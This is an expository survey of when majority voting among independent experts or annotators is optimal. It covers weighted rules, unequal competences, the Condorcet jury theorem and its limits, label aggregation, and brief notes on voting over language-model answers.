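If all the experts have the same competence, the optimal weighted rule gives their votes equal weight. That weight is positive when their competence is above 1/2, so the rule becomes majority voting and the decision-maker does not need to know the exact competence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this argument to justify majority voting over repeated answers from a single language model, since every answer comes from an equally accurate source. The argument also requires the answers to be independent given the truth, which is a stronger assumption for one model than for several people.

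Majority voting can also be the best rule when competences differ, as long as they do not differ too much. For an odd number of experts, N, the condition is that the (N + 1)/2 smallest weights add up to at least as much as the (N − 1)/2 largest. Gradstein and Nitzan give this condition in *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules*, and *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) treats the same question. Majority voting is a mistake only if some minority outweighs the majority opposing it. The split that most favors the minority is the one where the most competent experts lose by a single vote to the least competent. If the minority does not outweigh the majority in that split, it does not in any other.

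The condition cannot hold if any expert is worse than chance. The smallest weight would then be negative, so the other small weights would have to add up to more than an equal number of larger ones, which is impossible.

For the three department heads, the condition is that the two smaller weights add up to at least the largest, or equivalently that the product of the two smaller odds is at least the largest odds. Suppose the best head has competence 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the other two each have competence 0.75, their odds are 3 to 1 and the product is 9, so majority voting and the best head alone both err with probability 0.1. If the other two have competence 0.8 instead, the majority errs with probability 0.072, and the firm should take a vote. At 0.7, the majority's probability of error rises to 0.132, so the firm should leave the decision to the best head.

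How often majority voting is the best rule depends on how much competences vary. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, report simulations by Nitzan and Paroush in which five experts have competences chosen independently and uniformly between 1/2 and 1. Infinitely many sets of weights are possible, but many always lead to the same decisions, so only seven different rules exist for five experts, ignoring which expert gets which weight. The table lists the weights from the most to the least competent expert.

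| Weights | Probability that the rule is optimal |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.229 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (best expert alone) | 0.199 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.194 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.175 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.107 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.074 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (majority voting) | 0.022 |

Majority voting ranks last, and it does even worse in larger committees. Under the different assumption that the log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, Berend and Sapir find that majority voting has a 25% chance of being optimal with three experts, 1% with five and less than two in a million with nine.

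These figures make majority voting look worse than it is, because they measure how often it is the best rule but not how much accuracy it loses when another rule is better. For five experts with uniformly distributed competences, the majority errs with probability 0.104 on average, compared with 0.083 for the best of the five and 0.25 for one chosen at random. Majority voting therefore gives a decision-maker who knows nothing about the individual experts most of the gain over a random choice that would come from knowing which expert is best. Each of the other six rules in the table requires at least a partial ranking of the experts.

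### A committee of two strong and three weak experts

Romaniega Sancho's example of a committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 shows the effect of the weights. Majority voting errs with probability 0.123, while either of the two strong experts alone errs with probability 0.1. Counting all five votes equally is therefore worse than asking one strong expert.

The optimal weighted rule errs with probability 0.073. The two strong experts have a combined weight of 4.39 and the three weak ones 1.22, so the rule follows the strong experts whenever they agree. If they disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the weak experts decides. Its probability of error is therefore

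0.1 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.352 = 0.073,

where 0.18 is the probability that the strong experts disagree and 0.352 is the probability that the majority of the three weak experts is wrong. Without the weak experts, a coin would have to settle the disagreements and the error would be 0.1. The weak experts help because they vote only on the cases that the strong ones leave open.

Majority voting and the optimal rule differ only when both strong experts are on one side and all three weak experts are on the other. That happens in 5.4% of cases, and the strong experts are then right 96% of the time. Any weight for a strong expert more than one and a half times that of a weak expert produces the same decisions, so a decision-maker with only a rough idea of the competences could still use the optimal rule for this committee, provided he or she knew which two experts were strong.

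### The argument from ignorance

Suppose the decision-maker knows that the committee has two experts of competence 0.9 and three of competence 0.6, but not which experts have which competence. The table shows the probability of error for three rules, depending on which experts receive the extra weight.

| Rule | Lucky choice | Average over all choices | Unlucky choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one expert | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.400 |
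| Count two experts double | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.199 |
| Majority voting | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 |

Giving two experts the right extra weight reduces the error from 0.123 to 0.073, but giving it to two chosen at random raises the error to 0.144 on average. The same provably holds for every committee in which nobody is worse than chance, however much the members' competences differ.

If a rule treats all experts alike and all answers alike, its decision depends only on the size of the split. For each split of k votes against N − k, with k the larger number, such a rule either follows the majority or opposes it. The majority is right when exactly k experts are correct and wrong when exactly N − k are. Following the majority is therefore at least as good as opposing it if exactly k correct votes are at least as likely as exactly N − k.

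To see that they are, suppose that the correct experts are any set of N − k, and match that set with a larger set of k experts that contains it. Different small sets can always be matched with different large sets. With three experts and k = 2, for instance, {1} goes with {1, 2}, {2} with {2, 3} and {3} with {3, 1}. In general, each small set lies inside exactly as many large sets as each large set has small subsets, so a standard theorem on matchings guarantees that all the sets can be paired this way.

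The probability that only expert 1 is correct is p_1 q_2 q_3, and the probability that only experts 1 and 2 are correct is p_1 p_2 q_3. The second is at least as large because p_2 ≥ 1/2 ≥ q_2. Going from a small set to its partner always replaces some factors q_i with p_i, which never lowers the probability if every competence is at least 1/2. Adding up all the pairs shows that k correct votes are at least as likely as N − k. Majority voting is therefore the best of the rules that treat all experts alike and all answers alike.

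In the five-expert committee, exactly three experts are correct with probability 0.313 and exactly two with probability 0.108. A decision-maker who does not know which expert cast which vote will be right 74% of the time by following the majority in a three-to-two vote, and 96% of the time in a four-to-one vote. Someone who knew how each expert voted could do better by overruling the majority in some of the three-to-two votes, but the split alone is never a reason to do so.

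The previous argument does not directly cover rules that treat the experts differently, such as always following the first expert on the list. The error of such a rule, averaged over all orders of the same experts, equals its error when the experts are first shuffled at random, which makes the rule treat them alike. A similar average over exchanging yes and no deals with rules that favour one answer. By the previous argument, the average cannot be lower than the error of majority voting, which is the same for every order, so the other rule does no better than majority voting in at least one order.

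Majority voting therefore minimises the worst-case error over any class of committees that satisfies two conditions: no expert is worse than chance, and every reordering of a committee in the class is also in the class. The second condition formalises the assumption that the decision-maker knows nothing that distinguishes the experts.

The result is weak if the class is large enough to include the committee whose members all guess. Every rule then has a worst-case error of 1/2, so minimising the worst case does not favour majority voting over a coin toss. The result is informative for narrower classes, such as all the orders of the five competences above, where majority voting guarantees an error of 0.123 and no other rule can guarantee less.

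### An average above one half is not enough

The matching argument requires every expert to be at least as good as chance. An average competence above 1/2 is not enough, though it would be an easier assumption to defend, since one might believe that a profession is competent on the whole without vouching for every member. For example, three experts with competences 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an average competence of 0.55, but when they all agree, they are more often wrong than right. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.032, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.038.

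The third expert is almost always wrong, so when the other two agree with that expert, they are probably wrong too. A two-to-one majority is right about 67% of the time, since the dissenter is usually the third expert. Majority voting errs with probability 0.344. The rule that follows two-to-one majorities but reverses unanimous votes errs with probability 0.338, and it also treats all experts alike and all answers alike. It is one of the three rules that positive responsiveness excluded earlier, so May's conditions rule out the more accurate choice here.

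Reversing unanimous votes gains very little, and few people would defend it. The larger loss comes from not knowing who the bad expert is. A decision-maker who knew could do the opposite of that expert's advice and be wrong only 5% of the time. A person trying to answer correctly is unlikely to be wrong as often as this expert, but an instrument with its labels reversed could be.

### Experts drawn from a population

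The conclusion changes if the committee is a random sample. Suppose the decision-maker picks each expert independently from a large population with an average competence of 0.55. Before the vote, each chosen expert is right with probability 0.55, however much competence varies in the population. Because the choices are independent, the votes on a single question have the same probabilities as if every expert had competence 0.55. Majority voting is then the best single-question rule, even compared with rules that treat experts differently, whenever the population average is above 1/2.

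The population may even consist of the same kinds of expert as before, two thirds with competence 0.8 and one third with competence 0.05. Three experts drawn at random are unanimously right with probability 0.55³ = 0.166 and unanimously wrong with probability 0.45³ = 0.091. Unanimity is now a good sign because it suggests that the sample contains no bad expert, whereas the fixed committee always contained exactly one.

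Whether a decision-maker should reason from a population or from a fixed committee depends on how the experts were chosen. A website that assigns each question to whoever is online is close to random sampling. A hospital's five anaesthetists are a fixed group, so one who is much worse than chance will still be there for the next patient. The population argument also applies only to the first question. If the same committee answers many questions, the decision-maker can begin to infer from patterns of agreement who is good, and equal weights may no longer be best.

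Not knowing which expert is better favours majority voting only if the experts' average competence is above 1/2. Romaniega Sancho considers an unlimited number of experts whose competences are drawn independently from a distribution centred on exactly 1/2, which he takes as a neutral starting point for somebody with no evidence about whether the experts are any good. He proves that the error of majority voting then almost surely fails to tend to zero as the committee grows.

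### Experts who lean towards one answer

The arguments so far assume that each expert is as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) drop that assumption in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*. Given the correct answer, their experts' votes are independent and have the same distribution, but the experts may lean towards one answer. The decision-maker does not know the distribution and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a rule's performance and that of the best rule for someone who knows the distribution.

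Each expert in their model sees some evidence, forms a probability b that the answer is yes, and then votes yes with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2λ(2b − 1))).

The number λ measures how rational the expert is. At λ = 0 the vote is a coin toss, and as λ grows the expert votes more reliably for the answer that seems more probable. Huang and colleagues prove that majority voting has the smallest worst-case regret as long as λ stays below a threshold that depends on the number of experts, but not when the experts are perfectly rational.

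Perfect rationality can hurt majority voting. Suppose, for example, that five rational experts vote yes only when they find conclusive proof, and that each finds it in 30% of the cases where the answer is yes. A single yes vote then proves that the answer is yes, but majority voting ignores it unless at least two other experts have also found proof. If yes and no are equally common, the majority errs with probability 0.42, while answering yes whenever any expert does errs with probability 0.08. A lone yes is much weaker evidence when experts sometimes vote at random. At λ = 1, for instance, even an expert who is certain that the answer is no votes yes 12% of the time.

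In the same model, noisy experts can be better as a group than rational ones. Huang and colleagues describe advisers who receive either a weak or a strong signal to sell a share. Rational advisers say "sell" in both cases, so asking more of them adds nothing, and they are right 75% of the time. Noisy advisers say "buy" fairly often after a weak signal and almost never after a strong one. One such adviser is right only about 71% of the time, but the frequency of "buy" in a group indicates how strong the signals were, and a decision-maker who uses the votes in the best way is right about 75.5% of the time. In this example, achieving that small gain requires knowing the distribution of signals. Huang and colleagues prove that in other cases majority voting is enough for a group of three or more to benefit.

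They also tested the idea with language models on a task about drawing balls from boxes and on multiple-choice mathematics questions. A model's temperature controls how random its answers are. With three or five answers per question, majority voting did better at a moderate temperature of 0.5 than at 0, where the model always gives its most probable answer.

### Uneven priors and a test on real data

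Majority voting also has to compete with prior knowledge about which answer is more common. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* had already described when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a vote biased towards one answer. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, whose work first appeared in 2025, ask a narrower question about people who label data for machine learning. If all the annotators have the same error rate q, below 1/2, and a share θ of the items has the true answer yes, when does majority voting give every item the same label as the optimal rule? For an odd number of annotators, the answer is that it does so exactly when

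q < θ < 1 − q.

This is because a prior can overturn a majority only if it is worth more votes than the majority's lead, and the smallest lead is one vote. The earlier example, with competence 0.8 and a prior worth 1.6 votes, fails the condition because the share of yes cases, 0.1, is less than the error rate of 0.2. The condition does not depend on the number of annotators, but in their simulations, when it fails, the loss of accuracy still shrinks towards zero as annotators are added, because leads of a single vote become rare.

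A decision-maker who does not know which answer is more common cannot use this correction. Averaging over the two possibilities, θ and 1 − θ, gives the same error as equal priors, so the argument from ignorance applies to the answers as well as to the experts.

If annotators have sensitivity ψ and specificity η, both above 1/2, a yes vote has weight a = log(ψ/(1 − η)) and a no vote has weight b = log(η/(1 − ψ)). The condition of Purificato and colleagues is then equivalent to

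|log(θ/(1 − θ)) + (N/2)(a − b)| < (a + b)/2.

The first term is the prior, and the second is the error that majority voting makes by counting yes and no votes equally. The second term grows with N, so if a and b differ at all, a large enough committee violates the condition. This need not reduce accuracy much, because large committees with both rates above 1/2 are nearly always right.

Purificato and colleagues compared majority voting with the optimal rule on four simulated data sets with three annotators and on four real collections of yes-or-no labels. For the real data, they estimated annotators' accuracy on each class from items with known answers, then assigned every annotator the average for each class. The table gives their results, and its condition column shows how they classified each data set.

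| Data | Share of each class | Accuracy on each class | Condition met | Majority voting | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, α | 20% / 80% | 0.70 / 0.70 | no | 0.786 | 0.841 |
| Simulated, β | 50% / 50% | 0.90 / 0.90 | yes | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Simulated, γ | 30% / 70% | 0.60 / 0.75 | yes | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Simulated, δ | 90% / 10% | 0.60 / 0.90 | no | 0.678 | 0.915 |
| SP | 50% / 50% | 0.57 / 0.65 | no | 0.887 | 0.891 |
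| SP_amt | 49% / 51% | 0.64 / 0.64 | yes | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| ZC_in | 78% / 22% | 0.58 / 0.51 | no | 0.740 | 0.784 |
| D-Product | 88% / 12% | 0.72 / 0.55 | no | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The simulations agree with the theory. Majority voting labeled every item as the optimal rule did where the condition holds, but it can do much worse where the condition fails. On δ, majority voting is right on 68% of the items, while giving every item the more common label would be right on 90%.

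By this classification, one of the four real collections meets the condition, but that count is uncertain. Purificato and colleagues say in their discussion that D-Product also meets it, but with three votes per item its published rates give 1.67 on the left of the inequality and 0.57 on the right, so it clearly fails. SP would pass with five votes per item, at 0.19 against 0.45. The condition would then hold for two of the four, SP and SP_amt, which are the two with balanced classes.

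In ZC_in, the annotators are so inaccurate on average that even five votes for the rarer class do not outweigh the prior. The optimal rule for those rates ignores the votes and always chooses the common class. Its accuracy of 0.784 is therefore almost the same as that class's share of the items, and is higher than the accuracy of majority voting.

Average rates describe some of these annotators poorly. Three independent annotators with the rates given for D-Product would have a correct majority on about 78% of the items, but the actual figure is 90.5%. Majority voting is optimal for identical annotators but need not be for real ones, and other methods beat it on two of the collections. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates each annotator's error rates from the votes on all the items, scored 0.940 on D-Product. On SP it scored only 0.502, no better than guessing, while a Bayesian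 method from 2019 scored 0.917. On SP_amt, none of the seven alternatives that Purificato and colleagues tried did better than majority voting.

Checking the condition in practice requires estimates of the annotators' accuracy and of how common each answer is. In most of the simulations, the inequality gave the same result with estimated values as with the true ones. Purificato and colleagues also prove that if a stricter test is passed, majority voting is optimal with high probability, but the test often fails even when majority voting is optimal.

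## Experts of unequal competence, 1983 to 2005

Condorcet's binomial sum applies only when every expert has the same competence. When competences differ, the majority's error is still easy to compute, but adding two experts who are better than chance can raise it, which cannot happen when all the experts are equally competent. Nor does the error always approach zero as the committee grows without limit. It can stay well above zero even if every member is better than chance. Between 1983 and 2005 a few economists, political scientists and mathematicians worked out when these results occur. They kept the assumptions that votes are independent given the correct answer and that each expert is equally accurate whether that answer is yes or no.

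### The number of correct votes

Let S be the number of correct votes. The probability that exactly k experts are right is a sum over all sets A of k experts:

P(S = k) = Σ_A ∏_{i in A} p_i × ∏_{i not in A} q_i.

Statisticians call this the Poisson binomial distribution, after Siméon Denis Poisson, who studied trials with unequal chances of success. If all the competences are equal, it becomes the ordinary binomial distribution.

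Going through the sets one by one soon becomes impractical, since 30 experts can produce more than a billion patterns of right and wrong votes. A quicker method adds the experts one at a time. Hong (2011), in *On Computing the Distribution Function for the Sum of Independent and Non-identical*, traces it to a 1984 paper by Barlow and Heidtmann. Let P_j(k) be the probability of k correct votes among the first j experts. There are k correct votes if there were already k and expert j is wrong, or if there were k − 1 and expert j is right. So

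P_j(k) = q_j P_{j−1}(k) + p_j P_{j−1}(k − 1).

The table applies this to experts of competence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Experts so far | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.900 | | |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.420 | 0.540 | |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.192 | 0.468 | 0.324 |

The 0.420 in the second row, for example, is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1. The majority is wrong when at most one of the three experts is right, so its probability of error is 0.016 + 0.192 = 0.208. For 101 experts, the table has about 5,000 entries. Hong's computer filled tables for up to 500 experts in under ten milliseconds.

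### The normal approximation

The recursion gives a number but doesn't show what the number depends on. For that a rougher formula is more useful. The expected number of correct votes is Σp_i, and its standard deviation is √(Σp_i q_i). The majority fails when S falls below N/2, so the natural measure of a committee's safety is the distance between the expected number and N/2, in standard deviations:

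z_N = (Σp_i − N/2) / √(Σp_i q_i).

If S roughly follows a normal curve, the probability of error is about Φ(−z_N), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For z_N equal to 1, 2 and 3, this gives errors of 0.159, 0.023 and 0.0013.

For the five-expert committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.949. So z_N is 1.1/0.949 = 1.16 and the approximate error is 0.123, which agrees with the exact value to three decimals. This close agreement is partly luck, since for three experts with competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 the approximation gives 0.213 and the exact error is 0.208.

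Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, quote a guarantee that the approximation is off by at most 0.7915 divided by the standard deviation. This limit is 0.83 for the five experts, which is too large to be useful, and it is still 0.016 for 10,001 experts with competences near 1/2. The approximation is usually much closer than the limit, but it can be far off proportionally when the majority's probability of error is very small. For 101 experts of competence 0.7, it gives 0.000006, less than half the true value of 0.000013. Hong also found it least accurate in the tails of the distribution.

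### Improving one expert

Suppose N is odd, and consider one expert, i. If fewer than (N − 1)/2 of the others are right, the majority is wrong whatever i does. If exactly (N − 1)/2 of them are right, the others are tied and i's vote decides the matter. Let D_i be the probability of such a tie. Then

E = P(fewer than (N − 1)/2 of the others are right) + q_i D_i.

Neither the first term nor D_i, the chance that i's vote is decisive, depends on i's own competence, so raising p_i by δ lowers the error by exactly δ × D_i. Since D_i cannot be negative, replacing an expert with a more competent one never makes the committee worse. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, use this fact to look for the best and worst ways of distributing competence within a committee.

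In the five-expert committee, a strong expert's vote is decisive with probability 0.302 and a weak expert's with probability 0.220. Training that adds 0.05 to one expert's competence would therefore lower the committee's probability of error more if a strong expert took it (by 0.015) than if a weak one did (by 0.011).

Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that if nobody is worse than chance, moving competence from a less competent expert to a more competent one, with the average unchanged, never raises the error. If an amount K moves from an expert with competence p_2 to one with competence p_1, where p_1 is at least as large as p_2, the chance that both are right falls by K(p_1 − p_2 + K), and so does the chance that both are wrong. The two therefore disagree more often, and when they disagree their votes cancel and the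 others decide.

The change matters only when the other experts are divided by a single vote. If their majority is wrong, the committee decides correctly only if both of the two experts are right, which has become less likely. If their majority is right, the committee errs only if both are wrong, which has also become less likely. When no expert is worse than chance, the others are right by one vote at least as often as they are wrong by one, so the change does not make the committee less likely to be right.

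Unequal competence lowers the majority's probability of error only slightly in the following examples, where three experts have an average competence of 0.7. The probability is 0.216 if they are equally competent, 0.212 for competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, 0.208 for 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.200 for 1, 0.6 and 0.5.

Unequal competence also makes the number of correct votes more predictable. Its variance can be written as

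Σp_i q_i = N p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average competence, so for a given average the variance is largest when everyone is equal. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, turned this observation into a theorem about the whole distribution. For an odd committee it implies that the error is no larger than that of N equal experts with competence p̄, provided that p̄ is at least 1/2 + 1/(2N). Individual experts may then be worse than chance. For 11 experts the average has to be at least 0.545, and for 101 experts at least 0.505. Somebody who knows only the average can therefore put it into Condorcet's formula and get an upper limit on the error. For the five experts, whose average is 0.72, the limit is 0.138, against a true error of 0.123.

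### Adding experts can hurt

Unlike improving an expert, adding one can raise the probability of error, because the newcomer's vote counts as much as everyone else's. If a decision-maker who has relied on one expert of competence 0.9 adds two of competence 0.6 and takes a majority vote, the probability of error rises from 0.1 to 0.208, even though both newcomers are more accurate than a coin toss.

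The comparison of rescued and spoiled decisions used for equal experts also works here. Let R be the probability that the existing committee is right by one vote and W the probability that it is wrong by one vote. Two newcomers i and j change the probability of error by

q_i q_j R − p_i p_j W.

With a single expert of competence 0.9, R is 0.9 and W is 0.1. The two newcomers are both wrong with probability 0.16 and both right with probability 0.36, so they overturn a correct decision with probability 0.144 and a wrong one with probability 0.036. The first probability is larger because the expert is right nine times as often as wrong, while the newcomers are right together only a little more than twice as often as they are wrong together.

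If the newcomers tossed coins, the error would be 0.3. Raising their competence from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it to 0.208, in line with the rule about improving experts. To avoid raising the error by joining, they would need a competence of 0.75, like the two weaker department heads in the earlier example. Adding weaker experts can also harm a larger group. Three experts of competence 0.9 have an error of 0.028, and adding two of 0.6 raises it to 0.057.

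### The average competence of a large committee

Small committees can therefore get worse as they grow. Grofman and colleagues stated in 1983, without proof, that whether the error eventually vanishes with further growth depends almost entirely on average competence. Owen and colleagues proved this six years later. The error tends to zero if the average stays fixed above 1/2 as the committee grows, and to one if it stays fixed below 1/2. If the average is exactly 1/2, the error of a large committee can be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61. The theorem holds however competence varies around the average, even if some experts are always wrong.

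The proof looks for the most harmful distribution of competence with a given average. When the average is only just above 1/2, the worst case is to make (N − 1)/2 of the experts infallible and share the remaining competence equally among the other (N + 1)/2. The infallible experts are one vote short of a majority, so much of their competence goes to waste. The committee is wrong whenever all the others are wrong, which has probability

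[(1 − p̄) × 2N/(N + 1)]^((N+1)/2).

For example, three experts with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average of 0.52, but their majority errs with probability 0.72² = 0.518.

This construction also explains the figures for an average of exactly 1/2. Each of the (N + 1)/2 fallible experts is then right with probability 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of correct votes among them is 1/2. In a large committee, the chance that none of them is right is close to e^(−1/2), or 0.61. Exchanging right and wrong gives the lower limit of 0.39.

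If the average exceeds 1/2 by more than roughly 0.4/N, Owen and colleagues' calculations indicate that equal competence is the worst case. The error is then at most that of Condorcet's equal experts, which tends to zero. Owen and colleagues did not prove exactly where equal competence becomes the worst case, but Hoeffding's theorem already shows that it is for every average of at least 1/2 + 1/(2N).

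A by-product of the theorem is that the majority in any odd committee of three or more does better than a coin toss if average competence exceeds 0.529. An average only slightly above 1/2 may have no practical value. Feld and Grofman take three experts with competences 0, 0.76 and 0.76, whose average is 0.507 and whose majority errs with probability 0.422. They then add copies of this group and settle ties by a coin toss. The error rises to 0.456 with six experts and is 0.443 with 30, still higher than with three. The theorem guarantees that the error approaches zero as the group grows, but by the normal approximation it takes about 7,400 experts to reduce it to 5%.

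### Why being better than a coin is not enough

The theorem assumes that average competence stays fixed as the committee grows, but the average may fall if experts who join later are less competent than those already there. Paroush (1997), in *Stay away from fair coins*, showed that the majority's probability of error may then fail to approach zero, even if every newcomer is better than chance.

His counterexample uses the log-odds weights from the optimal weighted rule. The first two experts have weights b_1 and b_2, with b_1 larger. The third expert's weight is half the difference b_1 − b_2, the fourth's is a quarter of it, the fifth's is an eighth, and so on. All these weights are positive, so every expert is more likely to be right than wrong. But the weights of the third and later experts always add up to less than b_1 − b_2, so the first expert outweighs all the others together, however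 many there are. The best possible rule is therefore to follow the first expert, whose probability of error is q_1. Majority voting cannot do better, so its probability of error never falls below q_1.

If the first two competences are 0.9 and 0.8, the sequence continues 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 and so on towards 1/2. The first expert alone errs with probability 0.1, and the majority of the first three errs with probability 0.124. By the normal approximation, the error is about 0.43 for 101 experts, and it tends to 1/2 as more are added, because the later experts are barely better than chance and their votes eventually outweigh those of the few competent ones.

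Paroush also shows that the error does tend to zero if every expert has competence of at least 1/2 + ε, where ε is a positive number that is the same for all experts. The proof starts with a committee whose members all have competence of exactly 1/2 + ε, for which Condorcet's theorem gives the result. Raising the experts one by one to their real competences cannot increase the error.

He also concludes that a democracy has reason to exclude people who would vote at random from its decisions. Such voters do lower the accuracy of a majority. If 50 coin-tossers join 51 experts of competence 0.7, the probability of error rises from about 0.1% to about 2%. But if a committee grows in these proportions, its average competence stays at about 0.6, so its error still tends to zero. Coin-tossers prevent this only if they, or people barely better, make up nearly all of a growing committee.

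### The exact condition

Paroush's condition is sufficient but stricter than it has to be, since competences may approach 1/2 as long as they do so slowly. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact boundary. For an infinite sequence of independent experts, of whom the first N vote, the error of majority voting tends to zero if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

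1. z_N = (Σp_i − N/2) / √(Σp_i q_i) tends to infinity.
2. For every sufficiently large N, more than half of the first N experts are infallible, with p_i = 1.

The second condition covers a case that the first does not. Suppose the first expert has competence 1/2, the next three are infallible, and after that experts who are always wrong alternate with experts who are always right. From the fifth expert on, the infallible experts always form a majority, so the committee is never wrong. But only the first expert's vote is uncertain, and z_N keeps alternating between 2 and 3.

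The first condition is sufficient by Chebyshev's inequality, which states that the chance of a quantity lying at least t away from its expected value is at most its variance divided by t². A majority can fail only if the number of correct votes falls at least Σp_i − N/2 below its expected value. The probability of error is therefore at most 1/z_N², which tends to zero as z_N tends to infinity.

Necessity is harder to prove. Berend and Paroush distinguish two cases, according to whether the total variance Σp_i q_i grows without limit.

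If it does, the central limit theorem applies and the error is close to Φ(−z_N) for large N. Suppose z_N does not tend to infinity. Then z_N is below some number C at infinitely many committee sizes. At those sizes the error stays above a value close to Φ(−C), which is positive, so the error cannot tend to zero.

If the total variance stays below some limit V, almost all the experts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and the normal curve no longer applies. Berend and Paroush then consider the experts whose competence is at least 1/2 but less than 1. If there are only finitely many, there is a positive probability that every fallible expert in the whole sequence is wrong on the same question. Only a majority of infallible experts can protect the committee from that, which is the second condition. If there are infinitely many and z_N does not tend to infinity, the expected number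 of correct votes keeps returning to within some fixed distance of N/2. A chosen handful of these fallible experts are all wrong with a positive probability that does not shrink as the committee grows. If the handful is large enough, the expected number of correct votes from everyone else is so far below N/2 that the majority fails at least half the time when the handful are all wrong, so the error does not vanish.

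For most purposes a simpler version is enough. Berend and Paroush call a sequence "reasonably balanced" if some fixed share of the experts have competences that stay a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1. They find it hard to imagine a practical case where this fails. The total variance then grows in proportion to N, and the condition becomes

(Σp_i − N/2) / √N = √N (p̄ − 1/2) → ∞.

The average competence may fall towards 1/2 as the number of experts N grows, but its lead over 1/2 must shrink more slowly than 1/√N for majority voting to become reliable. Hoeffding's bound already implied that this condition was sufficient, and Berend and Paroush showed that it is also necessary.

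### Three declines towards one half

The competences p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4√i) lie exactly on the boundary. The first expert has competence 0.75, the fourth 0.625, the hundredth 0.525 and the ten-thousandth 0.5025, so every expert is better than a coin toss. For large N, the expected number of correct votes exceeds N/2 by the sum of 1/(4√i), which is about √N/2. The standard deviation is also about √N/2, so the ratio z_N tends to 1 and the error tends to Φ(−1) = 0.159 instead of zero.

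The table compares this sequence with a faster and a slower decline. All three begin with an expert of competence 0.75. The figures for one and three experts are exact, and the others come from the normal approximation.

| N | p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4i) | p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4√i) | p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4i^(1/4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.227 | 0.195 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
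| 101 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.017 |
| 1,001 | 0.45 | 0.164 | 0.0001 |
| 10,001 | 0.48 | 0.160 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

In the last column competence also falls toward 1/2, but slowly enough for the probability of error to approach zero. The expected number of correct votes exceeds N/2 by about N^(3/4)/3, which grows faster than the standard deviation. Berend and Paroush show that the error also approaches zero whenever p_i = 1/2 + 1/i^h for all large i and h is less than 1/2. In the first column the excess over N/2 grows only like the logarithm of N, so the probability of error approaches 1/2 as experts are added.

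The theorem describes a limit as the number of experts grows, so it does not give the error for a committee of nine. It still shows a risk in asking the best experts first and working down a list, because adding weaker experts may reduce the error very little or increase it. In the first column, the error is lowest with one expert. In the middle column, going from 101 experts to 10,001 lowers the error by 0.015.

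### Committees drawn at random

As the example of the department heads showed, a majority of unequal experts can be less accurate than its best member. Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000), in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, show that if everyone is better than chance, the majority of an odd committee of three or more is more accurate than a member chosen at random. Feld and Grofman had reached essentially the same result in 1984 from their theorem about moving competence. They also proved that the majority is at least as accurate as the member of median competence.

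*Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Berend and Sapir, 2005) extends the comparison to committees of every size. In its model, a decision-maker draws m experts at random from a fixed pool, none worse than chance, and follows their majority, tossing a coin to break ties. The probability of error never rises as m increases. It stays the same when m goes from odd to even and falls when m goes from even to odd, unless the whole pool is guessing.

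Their proof is algebraic, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose a randomly chosen member leaves an even group. If the vote was not tied, the majority led by at least two, so it survives. If the vote was tied, the departing member is equally likely to come from either side, so the departure has the same effect as breaking the tie with a coin toss. An even group is therefore exactly as accurate, on average, as the odd group with one member fewer. If another expert instead joins an even group, the new vote matters only when there is a tie, which it breaks at least as accurately as a coin toss would.

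For a pool with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the probability of error is 0.22 for one expert drawn at random, 0.114 for three drawn at random and 0.057 for all five. For the three best experts alone, it is 0.028. A decision-maker should therefore consult all five unless they know which two are weak, in which case they should leave those two out.

### When particular newcomers help

If the decision-maker knows something about the people who might join, the quantities R and W give a more exact answer. Take one newcomer to an odd committee first, with a coin toss for ties. As with equal experts, the new vote matters only when the majority leads by one. It lowers the error if p/q is greater than R/W, or equivalently if

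p > R/(R + W).

The right-hand side is the existing committee's accuracy when it decides by a margin of one vote, so a newcomer has to be more accurate than that.

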